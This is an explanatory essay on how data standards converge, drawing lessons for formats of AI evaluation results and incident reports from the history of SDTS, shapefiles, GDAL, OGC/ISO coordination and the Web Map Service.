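# How Data Standards Converge, and What That Implies for AI Safety Evaluation and Reporting

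## What a data standard is and how formats become common

A data standard is a set of published rules for recording one kind of information, so that one organisation's software can read another's records. The rules define a *format*, which is how the data is arranged for storage or sending, and usually a *schema*, which lists the fields a record may or must contain and the type of data permitted in each. Anyone can publish such rules, but strictly speaking they are only a *specification* until a standards body approves them as a *standard*. A specification that comes into general use without approval is a *de facto standard*.

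Records about artificial intelligence (AI) mostly lack such agreement. Published reports give one language model, LLaMA 65B, scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a test of multiple-choice exam questions. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) traces the gap to different *evaluation harnesses*, the programs that run a model on a set of test tasks and score its answers. A reader who has only the two scores and the name of the test cannot tell that they came from the same model run with different software.

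The same difficulty affects three kinds of record that matter for AI safety. Evaluation results show how a model did on tests of its abilities or behaviour. Incident reports describe events in which an AI system caused harm or, under some definitions, could have. System documentation, whether published or filed, describes the data, uses, limits and safeguards of a model or system. Developers, outside evaluators and governments all write such records, mostly in their own ways. Mapping agencies had this problem from the 1980s on, and hospitals, company reporting departments and financial regulators have had it since, so there is a fair amount of experience to draw on.

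### Format and meaning

Two organisations can share a format and still misread each other's records. Suppose two incident databases both have a "severity" field that holds a whole number from 0 to 5. Database A grades the harm that occurred, while database B grades the worst harm that could plausibly have followed. A hospital's AI system recommends ten times the correct dose of a drug, and a nurse notices before giving it. Database A records this *near miss*, an event that could have caused harm but did not, as a 0, and database B records it as a 5. Both entries are valid, so a program will merge them without an error message, but any average or trend computed from the merged column is worthless.

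The disagreement in this invented case also exists in practice. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) finds that some definitions of an AI incident include potential but unrealised harm and others exclude it. This causes friction between jurisdictions because a legal definition determines who has to do what. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) found no detailed classification of severity, types of harm, or root causes in the existing databases it examined.

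An extra field can sometimes settle what a value means. A score of 0.31 is good on a test of toxic language, where lower is better, and poor on a test of coding, where higher is better. A field that records the direction of the score removes the ambiguity with little effort. Severity is harder, since people first have to agree on what they are grading. A *mapping*, the table that shows which field in one schema corresponds to which field in another, would pair "severity" with "severity" and appear correct even if the two schemas graded different things. A common file layout is therefore not enough for *convergence*, the state in which most producers and users of a kind of record share one format, or use formats that convert without losing needed information.

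### Five routes to a common format

Formats become common mainly through the *network effect*, in which a product becomes more useful to each user as more people adopt it. *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) gave an early economic analysis. *Forking, Fragmentation, and Splintering* (Simcoe and Watson, 2019) distinguishes direct effects from indirect ones. With test results, the direct effect is that each laboratory publishing in a format gives the others more results to compare with their own. The indirect effect is that a format with many users attracts programmers who write software for it, and the software attracts more users.

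Network effects favour agreement on a common format, but they don't determine which format wins or who bears the cost of reaching agreement. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) describes four ways industries reach compatibility.

In **decentralised adoption**, everyone chooses independently, and a format wins as its user base grows. This can be quick, and it can also show that a single format isn't necessary. Several digital image formats coexist, for example, because they strike different balances between quality and file size. Those who back a losing format have to write off their investment, and fear of this makes others wait. Adoption of the DVD slowed for a time when the backers of DIVX, a rival video disc format, announced it before its release.

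Some formats become common through **negotiation in a standards body**. Some of these bodies are *formal standards bodies* such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national standards institutes. Others are *consortia*, membership organisations of firms, agencies and universities that write specifications outside the formal system. Both work by consensus, which means broad support rather than unanimity. *Compatibility Standards and the Market for Telecommunications Services* (Besen and Saloner, 1988) reports that an ISO draft at that time needed the votes of 75 percent of the members taking part in the technical committee. Comparing proposals openly tends to produce better designs, but it is slow, particularly where participants can block one another. Committees often escape a deadlock by agreeing on a partial standard with room for each vendor's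 own options, so some incompatibility remains.

A format can become common when a dominant supplier or a very large customer picks it and the rest adopt it. AT&T, for example, long set the rules for connecting equipment to the American telephone network. This is the fastest route, but the outcome depends on what the leader wants. AOL, the largest instant messaging service of the late 1990s, had published its messaging protocol, but it still blocked every early attempt by rivals to connect without permission. Most users were already on its network, so it had little to gain from letting them message people on other services.

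A **converter** is software that turns records from one format into another. It lets everyone keep their current format without agreeing on anything beforehand. However, translation reduces quality, and someone has to maintain the converters. A rival can also obstruct them, as Nintendo did when Atari built an adapter for Nintendo's games.

A *mandate* is a legal or procurement rule that requires a particular format or report. Farrell and Simcoe treat government as one more actor with enough weight to impose a standard. Mandates are treated separately here because a legal duty also binds organisations that would gain nothing by agreeing. Besen and Saloner explain that this can matter in fields such as weights and measures, time and language, where everyone would benefit from a standard and hardly anyone minds which one is chosen. Each party's gain is smaller than the cost of attending the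 meetings, so nobody does the work. Batzner and colleagues describe the infrastructure for AI evaluation in similar terms, as something all stakeholders need but none has enough incentive to build alone. The risks of a mandate are that officials lack the technical knowledge, that industry captures the regulator, and that users are locked in to whatever format the rule named.

Farrell and Simcoe cite a count of 250 compatibility standards in a typical laptop, of which 44 percent came from consortia, 36 percent from accredited standards bodies and 20 percent from single companies. They warn that there is little systematic evidence on which of these routes works best, so much of the argument rests on theory and individual cases.

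### A game with two formats

Game theory shows why agreement can fail even when everyone wants it. For example, two laboratories that publish test results might have built their software around different formats, Lab 1 around format A and Lab 2 around format B. Each gains 2 units a year, say weeks of saved work, from using its own format, and 6 units if both use the same one. The payoffs follow Simcoe and Watson's model, and each cell lists Lab 1's gain first.

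| | Lab 2 uses A | Lab 2 uses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab 1 uses A** | 8, 6 | 2, 2 |
| **Lab 1 uses B** | 0, 0 | 6, 8 |

Both labs do better by agreeing on either format than by each keeping its own. Once they agree, neither has a reason to switch, so this kind of standard needs no enforcement. Reaching agreement is difficult because the labs prefer different formats, with each getting 8 from its preferred format and 6 from the other.

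If the labs choose at the same moment without talking, each may gamble that the other will give way. If *b* is the private gain (2) and *c* is the gain from agreement (6), the gamble is stable when each lab picks its own format with probability (*b* + *c*)/(2*c*), which here is 2/3. Lab 1 then expects 2 + 6 × 1/3 = 4 from format A and 6 × 2/3 = 4 from format B. The labs end up on the same format four times in nine, and each expects 4, less than the 6 it would get if both used the other lab's format.

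Agreement is less likely when labs are attached to their existing formats. If the private gain rises from 2 to 5, because each lab now has years of archived results and a lot of software to rewrite, the chance of agreement falls from 44 to about 15 percent. If it rises to 7, above the gain from agreement, each lab keeps its own format whatever the other does. A common format would still produce 19 units in total, against 14 for separate ones, so the lab whose format won could pay the other to switch and leave both better off. Besen and Saloner count such side payments among the things that make consensus possible. Labs can also make these payments without cash, for example if the winner licenses its technology at a low price or a compromise standard borrows from both designs.

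Farrell and Saloner's *Coordination through Committees and Markets* (1988) compares two ways of playing this kind of game. In their model of a committee, the parties negotiate before anyone makes an irrevocable choice. In their model of a market, the parties don't talk, each can commit irrevocably at any time, and they agree if one commits first and the other follows. Farrell and Saloner show that the committee is slower but reaches agreement more often, and that it does better overall even after allowing for the value of speed.

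The payoffs in the table show how this can happen. Suppose that each round of waiting reduces all gains by a tenth. In the market, a lab that commits first gets 8 and the follower gets 6, but if both commit to their own formats in the same round, each gets 2 permanently. In the mixed-strategy equilibrium, each lab commits with probability 4/9 per round. The process ends after 1.4 rounds on average, with a 2/7 chance of a permanent split, and each lab's expected payoff is about 5.3.

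If the labs clash in the committee, they only have to hold another round of talks. Each lab gives way with a probability of about 0.27 per round, and a coin toss decides if both give way at once. Talks last 2.2 rounds on average and always end in agreement, and each lab's expected payoff is about 6.3. Delay cannot push that payoff below 6, because either lab can get 6 at once by conceding. A lab in the market lacks this guarantee because it can only follow a rival that has already moved.

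Real committees have more than two members, and some may prefer no standard, so the model overstates how well committees work. Farrell and Saloner's third case, a hybrid in which the parties negotiate but either may also go ahead alone, is probably closer to practice. It also improves on the pure committee.

For example, in early 1997 two incompatible designs for faster modems reached the market, X2 from US Robotics and K56Flex from a group led by Rockwell. By October, just over half of internet providers had upgraded, split between the two designs, but none of the major providers had. In February 1998 the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, announced a consensus on a design that combined elements of both. It had never agreed on a standard so quickly. Stalled sales had put pressure on the committee. US Robotics had used its market lead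 to get more of its patented technology into the standard, which it then promptly endorsed. Sales were strong once the standard was in place.

### What converters solve, and what they can spoil

If agreement on one format is out of reach, converters seem the obvious solution, and the first problem is how many are needed. Converting format X to format Y takes one converter, and converting back takes another, so converting directly between every pair of *n* formats takes *n*(*n* − 1) converters. The alternative is a *hub*, a common format that all the others convert to and from. Each format then needs one converter into the hub and one out of it, or 2*n* in total.

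With three formats, converting directly and converting through a hub each take six converters. Batzner and colleagues counted 31 reporting formats for AI evaluation results, which would take 930 converters directly but 62 through a hub. Adding another format would require 62 more direct converters, or two more with a hub.

With a hub, every record goes through two translations, and a field that the hub lacks is lost even if the formats at both ends have it. People therefore still have to agree on common meanings, because somebody must decide which fields the hub holds and what a field such as "severity" means.

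Converters can also leave a community worse off than it would have been without them. *The Provision of (Two-Way) Converters in the Transition Process* (Choi, 1995) recounts an earlier theoretical result that the availability of converters can lead to less compatibility than there would be otherwise. The same thing can happen with the two laboratories. Suppose that Lab 1 has committed to format A, and Lab 2 is about to follow and gain 6. A two-way converter then becomes available that preserves 80 percent of the benefit of agreement and reduces Lab 2's gain by half a unit. Lab 2 now does better to keep format B, for 2 + 4.8 − 0.5 = 6.3. Lab 1's gain drops from 8 to 6.8. Their combined gain is 13.1 instead of 14, because Lab 2 had no reason to consider Lab 1's loss. Besen and Saloner point out that users press manufacturers less hard to standardise while they can patch systems together. They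 also see an advantage in the resulting delay in standardisation, which gives people time to learn more about the competing designs before they choose.

In Choi's own model, users of an old technology face a steady stream of newcomers who adopt a new, incompatible one. A two-way converter helps both groups whichever one buys it, so each would prefer that the other pay. When the old users buy it, they consider only their own benefit and wait exactly twice as long as would be best for everyone. If the old group is large enough, the newcomers pay instead, and they keep paying even after their network has outgrown the old one.

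These results do not always hold. *Compatibility and Proprietary Standards* models two competing firms that negotiate over conversion between their digital products. Unless network effects are very large, the firms agree to supply converters cheaply to all customers, and both gain. Much depends on whether the people who would benefit can bargain with each other. That would be much harder for the scattered users of 31 formats than for two firms, and among those users a converter gets built when someone is willing to pay for everyone else's convenience.

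## 1980–2014: a US transfer standard that was mandatory and fell out of use

In the 1970s and 1980s, American government agencies began keeping maps on computers in different formats. The US Geological Survey (USGS), the federal mapping agency, had one format for the lines on its maps and another for ground elevations. The Census Bureau had a third for streets and boundaries. Each maker of *geographic information systems* (GIS), the programs that store and analyse map data, also had its own. An agency that wanted another agency's streams or county lines had to write a converter or digitise the map again. Rossmeissl and Irby wrote in *Implementing the Spatial Data Transfer Standard* that the lack of uniform standards hindered data exchange.

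The remedy was the Spatial Data Transfer Standard (SDTS). Its designers intended it as an intermediate format for moving data between different geographic information systems (GIS). Federal agencies had to use it from 1994, but by 2013 the agencies responsible for it had stopped using it.

USGS became the lead agency for such standards in 1980 and counts twelve years of work from then. In 1982 a committee of the American Congress on Surveying and Mapping, a professional society, began drafting exchange standards. Its members came from universities, agencies and firms. A committee of federal agencies began a second draft in 1985. A joint task force merged the two in 1987 and published the result in January 1988 as a special issue of the journal *The American Cartographer*. A review board then tested and revised the draft until February 1992, according to *Approach to data exchange* (1992).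 The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which issued computing standards for federal agencies, approved the revised draft that July.

### A standard for any kind of map

The drafters wanted to move map data between any two computer systems without losing information, so SDTS had to be able to describe whatever anyone might send. *Issues and Prospects for the Next Generation of the Spatial Data Transfer* (Arctur, Hair and colleagues, 1998) describes the standard's three levels. The top level defines what a map can contain, including points, lines, areas and grid cells, the real-world features they represent, and the attributes of those features. The middle level sorts the contents of a transfer into modules. The bottom level specifies how programs write the modules to disk, using ISO 8211, an existing international standard for files that include their own description.

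A transfer was a folder of files, generally one per module. According to the Library of Congress' *Spatial Data Transfer Standard*, an entry in its guide to file formats, each file name has four letters for the dataset followed by four for the module. For an invented dataset HYDR, the file HYDRIDEN.DDF would identify the transfer and HYDRDQHL.DDF would record where the data came from. HYDRMDEF.DDF and HYDRMDOM.DDF would hold the data dictionary, with the definition of each term and the values it may take.

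The quality report and the dictionary were sent with the data, so someone who received a map of streams could look up what the producer meant by "stream" and how far to trust the lines. One part of the standard also catalogued common terms from topographic maps and nautical charts. SDTS covered the meaning of data as well as its layout, which few formats of the time did.

### Why software needed a profile first

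Because SDTS could hold almost anything, two producers could encode the same roads in different, equally valid ways, and a program that read SDTS would have had to handle all of them. USGS's 1995 fact sheet *Spatial Data Transfer Standard (SDTS)* recommended solving this by first defining a *profile*, a restricted or extended version of a standard for one use, and then writing software that handled only the options in that profile.

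For example, one stretch of road can carry two route numbers, and one route number can cover many stretches. Relationships can be one-to-one, one-to-many, many-to-one or many-to-many, and the type must be specified before a program can build its tables. The base standard had no adequate way to declare which type a dataset used and left this to each profile. Under the first profile, producers put the flag "JJ" in a comment field if the data had one-to-many or many-to-many relationships, but the flag did not distinguish between the two.

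That first profile was the Topological Vector Profile. It covered maps made of lines and areas that also record *topology*, meaning which lines meet at each junction and which areas lie on either side of each line. Topology helps with tasks such as finding a route, but it takes a lot of work to build and check. Arctur and colleagues call this one of the most complex profiles and report that it confined SDTS converters for line and area maps to the more sophisticated and expensive GIS products. Some programs put a map's point, line and area features in one module, while others needed a separate module for each. The profile also permitted both, so one vendor's valid file might not open in another vendor's valid software.

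### A mandate ahead of its software

SDTS almost certainly became compulsory in February 1994, the date given in the 1995 fact sheet. A 1999 USGS sheet gives June 1994, but it seems to have confused the start of the mandate with the Secretary of Commerce's approval that month of a revised version, which included the first profile. That revision took effect only on 30 December, so it could not have created a duty in June. If the February date is right, the mandate began four months before the first profile was approved. *Conformance testing for the spatial data transfer standard* (1994) describes agencies and vendors as still developing the software to write and read SDTS files.

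The requirement to use SDTS was fairly loose. Under NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 173-1, Spatial Data Transfer Standard* (1994), it applied when agencies transferred map data between dissimilar systems, inside or outside government. It was not intended for files that a particular program could open directly, so agencies could keep publishing those. The head of an agency could also waive the requirement if it would harm the agency's work or cost too much. State governments and firms did not have to use SDTS, whereas the European Union's later law on environmental map data covered regional as well as national authorities.

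Further profiles came slowly. The profile for raster data (gridded data such as images and elevations) was almost finished when the drafters received a strong request to support an image format used by the US military and NATO. They then considered adding GeoTIFF, an image format in wide use. A profile for precise survey points was approved by October 1997 and the raster profile by 1999.

Firms and government bodies interrupted work on a proposed SDTS profile for transport networks by asking the drafters to build in the Geographic Data File (GDF), a rival European format for road data aimed mainly at car navigation. The two camps also met in international standards meetings, which a Map Happenings blogger recalls in *Why Geospatial Data is Stuck in the Year 1955* as "excruciatingly tedious" and fruitless. The blogger thinks neither format has really taken hold since. That is a little harsh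 on GDF, which Arctur and colleagues describe as widely used in the intelligent transport industry, but it holds for the general exchange of street data. The transport profile never became part of SDTS.

A change in the law added to the delay. Congress had replaced the act behind the federal computing standards, and agencies now had to look first to national and international standards. Richard Hogan, a USGS official who helped oversee SDTS, described the change in 1996 emails that survive on py-iso8211's *Withdrawal of FIPS / Usage of ISO standards*. NIST sent SDTS to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) and declined to process revisions in the meantime. The Federal Geographic Data Committee (FGDC), which coordinates map data across the government, took over approving profiles. ANSI approved SDTS in June 1998.

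USGS supported the standard by converting its line maps and elevation models at 1:24,000, the scale of its detailed topographic sheets. By 1999 it offered both series as free downloads, along with line maps of the country at 1:2,000,000. It also gave away a program for viewing the files and helped vendors test their converters. USGS took its download figures as a sign of growing acceptance, but the same data was available in other formats, so the figures show at most that people wanted the maps.

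### The shapefile

In 1994, the year the mandate took effect, the GIS company Esri published a much simpler format, the shapefile, in its *ArcView Version 2 Shapefile Technical Description*. The 1998 publication date given in the Library of Congress' *ESRI Shapefile* is that of a later edition.

A shapefile consists of at least three files. The first (.shp) lists the shapes, each as a series of coordinates. The second (.shx) records where each shape begins, so a program can jump straight to it. The third (.dbf) is a table in the format of dBASE, a common database program, with one row of attributes per shape. Only their order connects the rows to the shapes, so the third row describes the third shape. A shapefile can hold points, lines or areas, but not a mixture.

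The shapefile lacks much of what SDTS carried. It stores the border between two neighbouring counties twice, once for each county, and doesn't record that they touch. Its three required files have no place for the quality or origin of the data, and the coordinate system goes in an optional fourth file. Field names can't exceed ten characters, so someone who finds a column called POP_DEN has to guess whether it means people per square mile or per square kilometre.

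Esri's paper presents these omissions as an advantage. Without topology, shapefiles drew faster, were easier to edit and usually took up less disk space. They were also easier for other people's programs to read and write, and the paper contained everything a programmer needed to do so without buying Esri's software. Free code for reading and writing shapefiles soon followed. The notes to OSGeo's *Shapefile C Library V1.2* (2001) give another reason the format spread. It was apparently the only one that users of ArcView, Esri's desktop program, could edit, so anyone who used ArcView to change a map ended up with a shapefile.

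The shapefile became a de facto standard during the 1990s through the dominance of its supplier, Esri. Unlike AOL, which had blocked rival messaging services, Esri let other programs use its format. It sold software rather than access to a network, and every outside program that could write shapefiles gave ArcView more data to work on. Federal agencies, including USGS and the Census Bureau, distributed data in shapefiles, and by May 2024 the Library of Congress held more than 160,000 .shp files.

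The agreement covered only layout. The *Map Happenings* blogger compares a shapefile to a PDF, which specifies how a document is stored but not what is in it. According to the blogger, the about 600 American cities with more than 50,000 people all organise their street data differently, even though they typically use the same Esri software to produce it.

### GDAL, a hub made of software

Converters made it less important which format became dominant. In late 1998 the programmer Frank Warmerdam began writing what became GDAL, the Geospatial Data Abstraction Library, free code that other programs use to read and write map data. *GDAL/OGR and Geospatial Data IO Libraries* (Qin and Zhu, 2020) explains that GDAL has one general model of raster data and one of *vector* data, which means points, lines and areas. Each format has a *driver*, code that translates between that format and the general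 model.

To convert a shapefile to another vector format, GDAL's shapefile driver reads the file into layers of features, each with a geometry and attributes, plus a coordinate system. The other format's driver then writes those layers out. In July 2020 GDAL had 99 vector drivers, which could replace up to 9,702 direct converters. Free and commercial GIS programs now rely on GDAL, including Esri's ArcGIS.

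Passing data through GDAL loses its topology, the record of how features connect. GDAL's vector model doesn't include topology, so GDAL can read formats that store it but cannot write it. A user who converted an SDTS map of streams this way would have kept the lines but lost the information about how the streams connect.

GDAL did as software what SDTS had attempted as a file format. Nobody has to publish anything in GDAL's general model, so nobody had to agree to it in advance. The work falls to the people who maintain the drivers. In *RFC 108*, a proposal to prune the library, Rouault (2025) estimated that fewer than 1 percent of users need more than half of the code. Rouault listed the SDTS drivers for removal, giving only "obsolete" as the reason, and admitted that the maintainers could not be sure that all the listed drivers were unused. Arctur and colleagues had thought that the greatest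 strength of SDTS might be that people could decode its files at any time in the future. GDAL dropped SDTS in version 3.11, in May 2025. The maintainers later restored two other drivers from the list, but not those for SDTS, so people with old SDTS files now need an older version of GDAL or some other program.

### Withdrawal, and why it came to that

SDTS lost its official status in two steps. NIST's *Announcing Approval of Withdrawal of Seventeen (17) Federal Information Processing Standards* (2005) removed it from the list of federal computing standards on which the 1994 mandate had rested. The removal was probably routine, since SDTS was an ANSI standard by then and Hogan had predicted in 1996 that NIST would drop federal standards once they had national equivalents.

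The second step was to withdraw the standard. The FGDC still endorsed SDTS, and it asked the agencies that maintained the standard's seven parts whether the parts were still relevant. The agencies replied that they no longer used SDTS, according to FGDC's *Proposal To Withdraw Spatial Data Transfer Standard, Parts 1-7* (2013). The committee invited objections until 21 February 2014 and withdrew all seven parts that year. A USGS website for water data still offered a few SDTS datasets in February 2015.

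A lack of software could explain why SDTS was little used in its early years. Arctur and colleagues describe a deadlock in which vendors had little reason to support SDTS until customers asked for it, customers would not ask until there was plenty of data, and the agencies needed the vendors' software to produce the data. By 1999, however, USGS was giving away national map series in SDTS, and some GIS products could import them. The Library of Congress still found little use of SDTS for distributing data outside the federal government. People could import the USGS files into their own GIS and had no reason to export data in SDTS.

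Delay explains more, but the delay that mattered was in producing a profile for ordinary users, which came late or never. Despite twelve years of drafting, SDTS had federal approval two years before Esri published the shapefile, so it did not lose because it arrived second. Work on a profile for vector data without topology, the kind that shapefiles hold, had only recently begun in earnest when Arctur and colleagues were writing in the late 1990s. Among the seven final parts, the closest to such a profile is the one for computer-aided design files.

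People who tried SDTS mostly complained that it was complex. Canada's national archive recommended it for long-term storage but used it little, because each dataset required processing so many files. Much of the complexity came from national mapping agencies, which wanted audit trails, quality reports and elaborate data models that most desktop users did not need. Arctur and colleagues had a stake in SDTS, since four of the five worked at USGS and the fifth for a GIS vendor, and they were proposing a new profile to fix its problems. They had reason to present the faults as repairable, so their account of the faults is more credible than their optimism about fixing them.

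The web may have ended the remaining use of SDTS, but it was not the main cause of the standard's decline. The FGDC's notice lists Geography Markup Language, a web-era format, as the replacement for the SDTS file encoding. But the National Research Council's *National Spatial Data Infrastructure Partnership Programs* (2001) had already found that vendors' formats were competing with SDTS, and that the popularity of software partly decided which formats people used. When the National Geodetic Survey stopped offering its survey points in SDTS, it switched to plain text and shapefiles, a format as old as the SDTS mandate.

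The evidence suggests that SDTS struggled mainly because it was so general. It could hold any map, but each kind of map needed its own profile, each profile needed its own round of consensus, and vendors had little to build until a round ended. Comparing SDTS with the shapefile doesn't cleanly test this explanation, because Esri's format was both simpler and attached to a popular product, and the record doesn't let us separate the two effects. The mandate could not make up for the missing profiles, since it bound the agencies that sent data but left recipients free to use other formats. Government purchasing might have pushed vendors harder, but in February 1994 a federal buyer who wanted software that could read SDTS had no approved profile to name in the contract and no finished test for checking the product.

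## 1994–2014: a consortium and a formal body divide the work

The Open Geospatial Consortium (OGC), called the Open GIS Consortium until 2004, writes specifications for map software. It began in 1994, the year SDTS became compulsory and Esri published the shapefile.

Its founders came from the users of GRASS, a free GIS that a US Army Corps of Engineers laboratory had developed since the early 1980s. GRASS had an open data format, but according to OGC's short history, that alone did not make it work with other packages. After the Corps decided to stop supporting GRASS, its users set up the Open GRASS Foundation in 1992 to find private backing. Commercial vendors had a grievance too. Several federal tenders in the early 1990s required software that could read one vendor's proprietary format, and Intergraph, Genasys and other bidders lost because their products could not.

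The foundation decided to standardise *interfaces*. An interface is an agreed set of requests that one program can send to another, together with the form of each answer. With a shared file format, an agency exports its road map and sends the recipient the whole file. With a shared interface, the recipient's program can request only the roads in one county and receive them directly from the agency's current database. Both programs keep their own way of storing data. In 1998, the FGDC expected shared interfaces to replace the mailing of entire data files.

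Genasys had shown in 1987 how little information two programs need to exchange. It connected its own GIS to GRASS so that both drew in the same window. The programs shared the corners of the visible area and the coordinate system, so when the user zoomed in with one, the other redrew its layer to match.

Public money sustained the project at first, according to OGC's longer history. The Corps laboratory and the Department of Agriculture's Soil Conservation Service gave the foundation paid work. PCI, a Canadian mapping software firm, was the first commercial sponsor, Camber Corporation provided offices, and Sun Microsystems gave workstations worth $80,000. A charitable foundation was unsuited to writing industry specifications, so the founders incorporated a trade association in August 1994. A NASA agreement that began that December helped pay to recruit members and set up the committee where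 they negotiated. OGC had 20 members at the end of 1994 and 182 five years later, including Oracle and Microsoft.

Under OGC's rules, at least three members must back a new proposal. A Technical Committee works out the text, and a Planning Committee reviews it from a business point of view. This second review can loosen a standard, as in 2007, when the Technical Committee recommended one data model as the "only" one for catalogues of map data and the Planning Committee changed the word to "preferred". Firms transfer the rights in the text to OGC when they submit technology, and anyone may implement the result without paying royalties. From 2008 OGC also approved some specifications that were already widely used outside it.

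### Simple Features

OGC's first specification dealt with points, lines and polygons. Programs of the time could communicate in several ways, so OGC asked for proposals covering three of them: SQL, the standard language for querying databases; Microsoft's OLE/COM; and CORBA, a vendor-neutral alternative to OLE/COM. Oil IT Journal's *ESRI input to Open GIS Consortium Specs* (1997) describes how rival vendors merged their submissions. Esri, IBM, Informix, MapInfo and Oracle combined theirs for SQL. Intergraph and Esri, direct competitors, led the group behind the OLE/COM version. OGC's members accepted all three versions in August 1997.

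The article relies mostly on Esri, which took credit for bringing the SQL camps together and said the proposals drew heavily on its designs. Esri had good reason to say so, but it was the only company to work on all three versions, so it risked little whichever one customers preferred.

In Simple Features, a feature is a real-world thing with attributes and a two-dimensional shape, and each shape refers to a named coordinate system. The SQL version includes a text notation in which a square one unit wide is written `POLYGON((0 0, 0 1, 1 1, 1 0, 0 0))`. The five pairs are the corners in order, with the starting corner repeated to close the outline. The SQL version also defines operations that a database must support, such as testing whether two polygons touch. Programs can therefore work out topology on request, so the producer doesn't have to build and check it in advance, which the first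 SDTS profile required.

The vendors did not settle on one way to store shapes inside the database. The SQL version allowed several, and Esri's representative said the group left users to choose among them. Committees often compromise this way, but the compromise did less damage here than it would have in a file format, because a program can query a database without depending on how it stores the shapes.

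### The agreement with ISO

ISO set up its own committee on geographic information, TC 211, in April 1994 after a Canadian proposal. Each participating national institute has one vote. *Mapping the Future of Geomatics* (Østensen, 1996), written by TC 211's chair, describes plans for a standard in 20 parts, all to reach the final draft stage by 1998. The parts covered terminology, geometry, data quality, encoding and services, so they overlapped a lot with OGC's plans. TC 211 was also slow, and published its first standard only in 2000.

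OGC and TC 211 could easily have written separate rules for the same data, and personal ties helped prevent this. Henry Tom, who led the US delegation to TC 211, had volunteered as OGC's link to the formal standards bodies before OGC existed. From 1997 the two organisations commented on each other's drafts and attended each other's meetings.

They then made a formal agreement, which TC 211 accepted at its Vienna meeting on 5 March 1999. The agreement created a coordination group to check that the right experts from both sides were working on the right questions. The group had no power over technical matters. The acceptance date comes from an OGC article written within about three months of the meeting, and *ISO/TC 211 and Geographic Information Standards* (Østensen, 2002) also gives 1999. GIM International's *30 years of geospatial standards* gives 1998, which is probably a mistake or the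 year drafting began.

ISO wrote mostly abstract models, and OGC wrote mostly specifications for programmers. ISO 19107, for example, defines what a surface is and how it relates to its boundary, but not how a program should encode one. An OGC implementation specification has to be detailed enough that developers working independently can write compatible programs. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *Position Paper from Spatial Standardization Study Group* (2000) describes ISO's texts becoming OGC's abstract specifications and OGC's mature specifications becoming ISO standards. By 2002 OGC had adopted ISO 19107 as its model of geometry, and TC 211 was processing four OGC specifications.

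Both sides gained from this. GIM International's *Levelling the GI Playing Field* points out that laws and regulations can require ISO standards, which gave OGC's work an official standing that a trade association could not confer. ISO received documents that programmers had often already implemented. ISO was much slower when it started from scratch. ISO 19115, its standard for describing datasets, took about four years and five rounds of voting to resolve some 1,500 comments, and the XML version that programmers needed came four years after that.

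The agreement did not remove every overlap. OGC and TC 211 had both begun work on encoding map data as text. After a long discussion that ended in early 2002, ISO adopted OGC's version as its project. Work also overlapped within ISO. While TC 211 was turning Simple Features into an ISO standard, a committee that ISO runs jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission was adding spatial data to SQL. TC 211's SQL version came out in 2004, and ISO withdrew it as redundant in 2018.

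### Testing a draft before approving it

OGC had taken three years to approve one specification, and by 1997 some members wanted a faster method. Doug Nebert of the FGDC wanted a web browser to fetch maps from several vendors' servers and combine them into one. He persuaded the committee to help pay for an experiment, which OGC called a testbed.

In October 1998 OGC invited firms to propose technology for the Web Mapping Testbed and named three federal bodies as its first sponsors (OGC, 1998). These were the FGDC, an Army mapping centre and the National Imagery and Mapping Agency (NIMA), which made maps for the military. The sponsors set the objectives and paid part of the participants' costs. A NIMA official said one reason for paying was that government organisations wanted to move away from specifications that only governments used (Route Fifty, *Techies hold their own GIS Woodstock*,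 1999).

From April 1999 the participants built servers and browser software to a shared draft, tested them with one another's products and revised the draft. OGC's *Breakthrough In Web-Based Geographic Information* (1999) lists 31 participants, including Esri, Intergraph, MapInfo, Oracle and Microsoft. On 10 September they showed officials and executives how the software could combine maps for a hurricane, using data from Mobile, Alabama. OGC published the draft for comment in December and approved it as the Web Map Service in April 2000, about eighteen months after the first call. A second testbed produced a revised version in 2001.

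The work went quickly partly because sponsors covered some of the cost that often deters people from writing a shared specification. Vendors also had a deadline and an audience of possible customers. Comparing the eighteen months with the twelve years that SDTS took would be unfair, because the web mapping draft covered far less, and the JTC 1 paper describes testbeds as suited to a limited number of low-risk developments.

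Testing also continued to improve the text after approval. Early versions of the Web Map Service defined an optional test layer for checking whether maps lined up. The editors deleted it in 2002 because in practice it was error-prone and did little to reveal misalignment.

### One request for a map

A Web Map Service is a program that draws a map on request and returns it as a picture. Under OGC's *Web Map Service Implementation Specification* (2002), every server must handle two requests. GetCapabilities returns a list of the server's layers, coordinate systems and picture formats. GetMap returns the map. A request for coastlines and roads around Mobile could consist of the server's web address followed by this text:

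```
VERSION=1.1.1&REQUEST=GetMap&LAYERS=COAST,ROADS&STYLES=,
&SRS=EPSG:4326&BBOX=-90,29,-86,32&WIDTH=800&HEIGHT=600
&FORMAT=image/png&TRANSPARENT=TRUE
```

| Parameter | Meaning |
|---|---|
| VERSION, REQUEST | The version of the specification, and the operation wanted |
| LAYERS | The layers to draw, with the leftmost at the bottom |
| STYLES | A drawing style for each layer; left empty, the server's default |
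| SRS | The coordinate system, here plain longitude and latitude |
| BBOX | The western, southern, eastern and northern edges of the map |
| WIDTH, HEIGHT | The size of the picture in pixels |
| FORMAT | The type of picture file |

Only the nine parameters in the table are required. The optional TRANSPARENT parameter makes the empty parts of the picture see-through. If the browser sends the same coordinate system, edges and size to a second server that holds satellite images of a hurricane, the two pictures line up exactly and the user sees the roads on top of the storm. The two servers share little more than what the two programs exchanged in 1987.

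The vendors did not have to agree on how to store a road, or even on what counts as one. One server's layer may be named ROADS and another's TRANSPORT_1M, and a person reads the list and picks one. But the user gets only a picture, and someone who wants to add up the length of the flooded roads needs the data itself. The optional GetFeatureInfo request, which returns information about whatever lies at a chosen pixel, is a poor substitute.

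A request can comply with even this small standard and still contain a mistake. In the specification's examples, the requested map runs from 97.105 degrees west to 78.794 degrees east, or from Texas to India. The image's proportions match the area only if both longitudes are west, so somebody left out a minus sign. A server would accept the request and return a badly squashed map.

In 2005 ISO approved a later version of the Web Map Service, 1.3.0, as ISO 19128. That version puts latitude before longitude in the coordinate system used above, so a program that supports both versions has to swap the numbers. GeoServer's *WMS reference*, the manual of a free map server, still describes 1.1.1 as the most widely used version. Most users apparently did not move to 1.3.0 despite ISO's approval.

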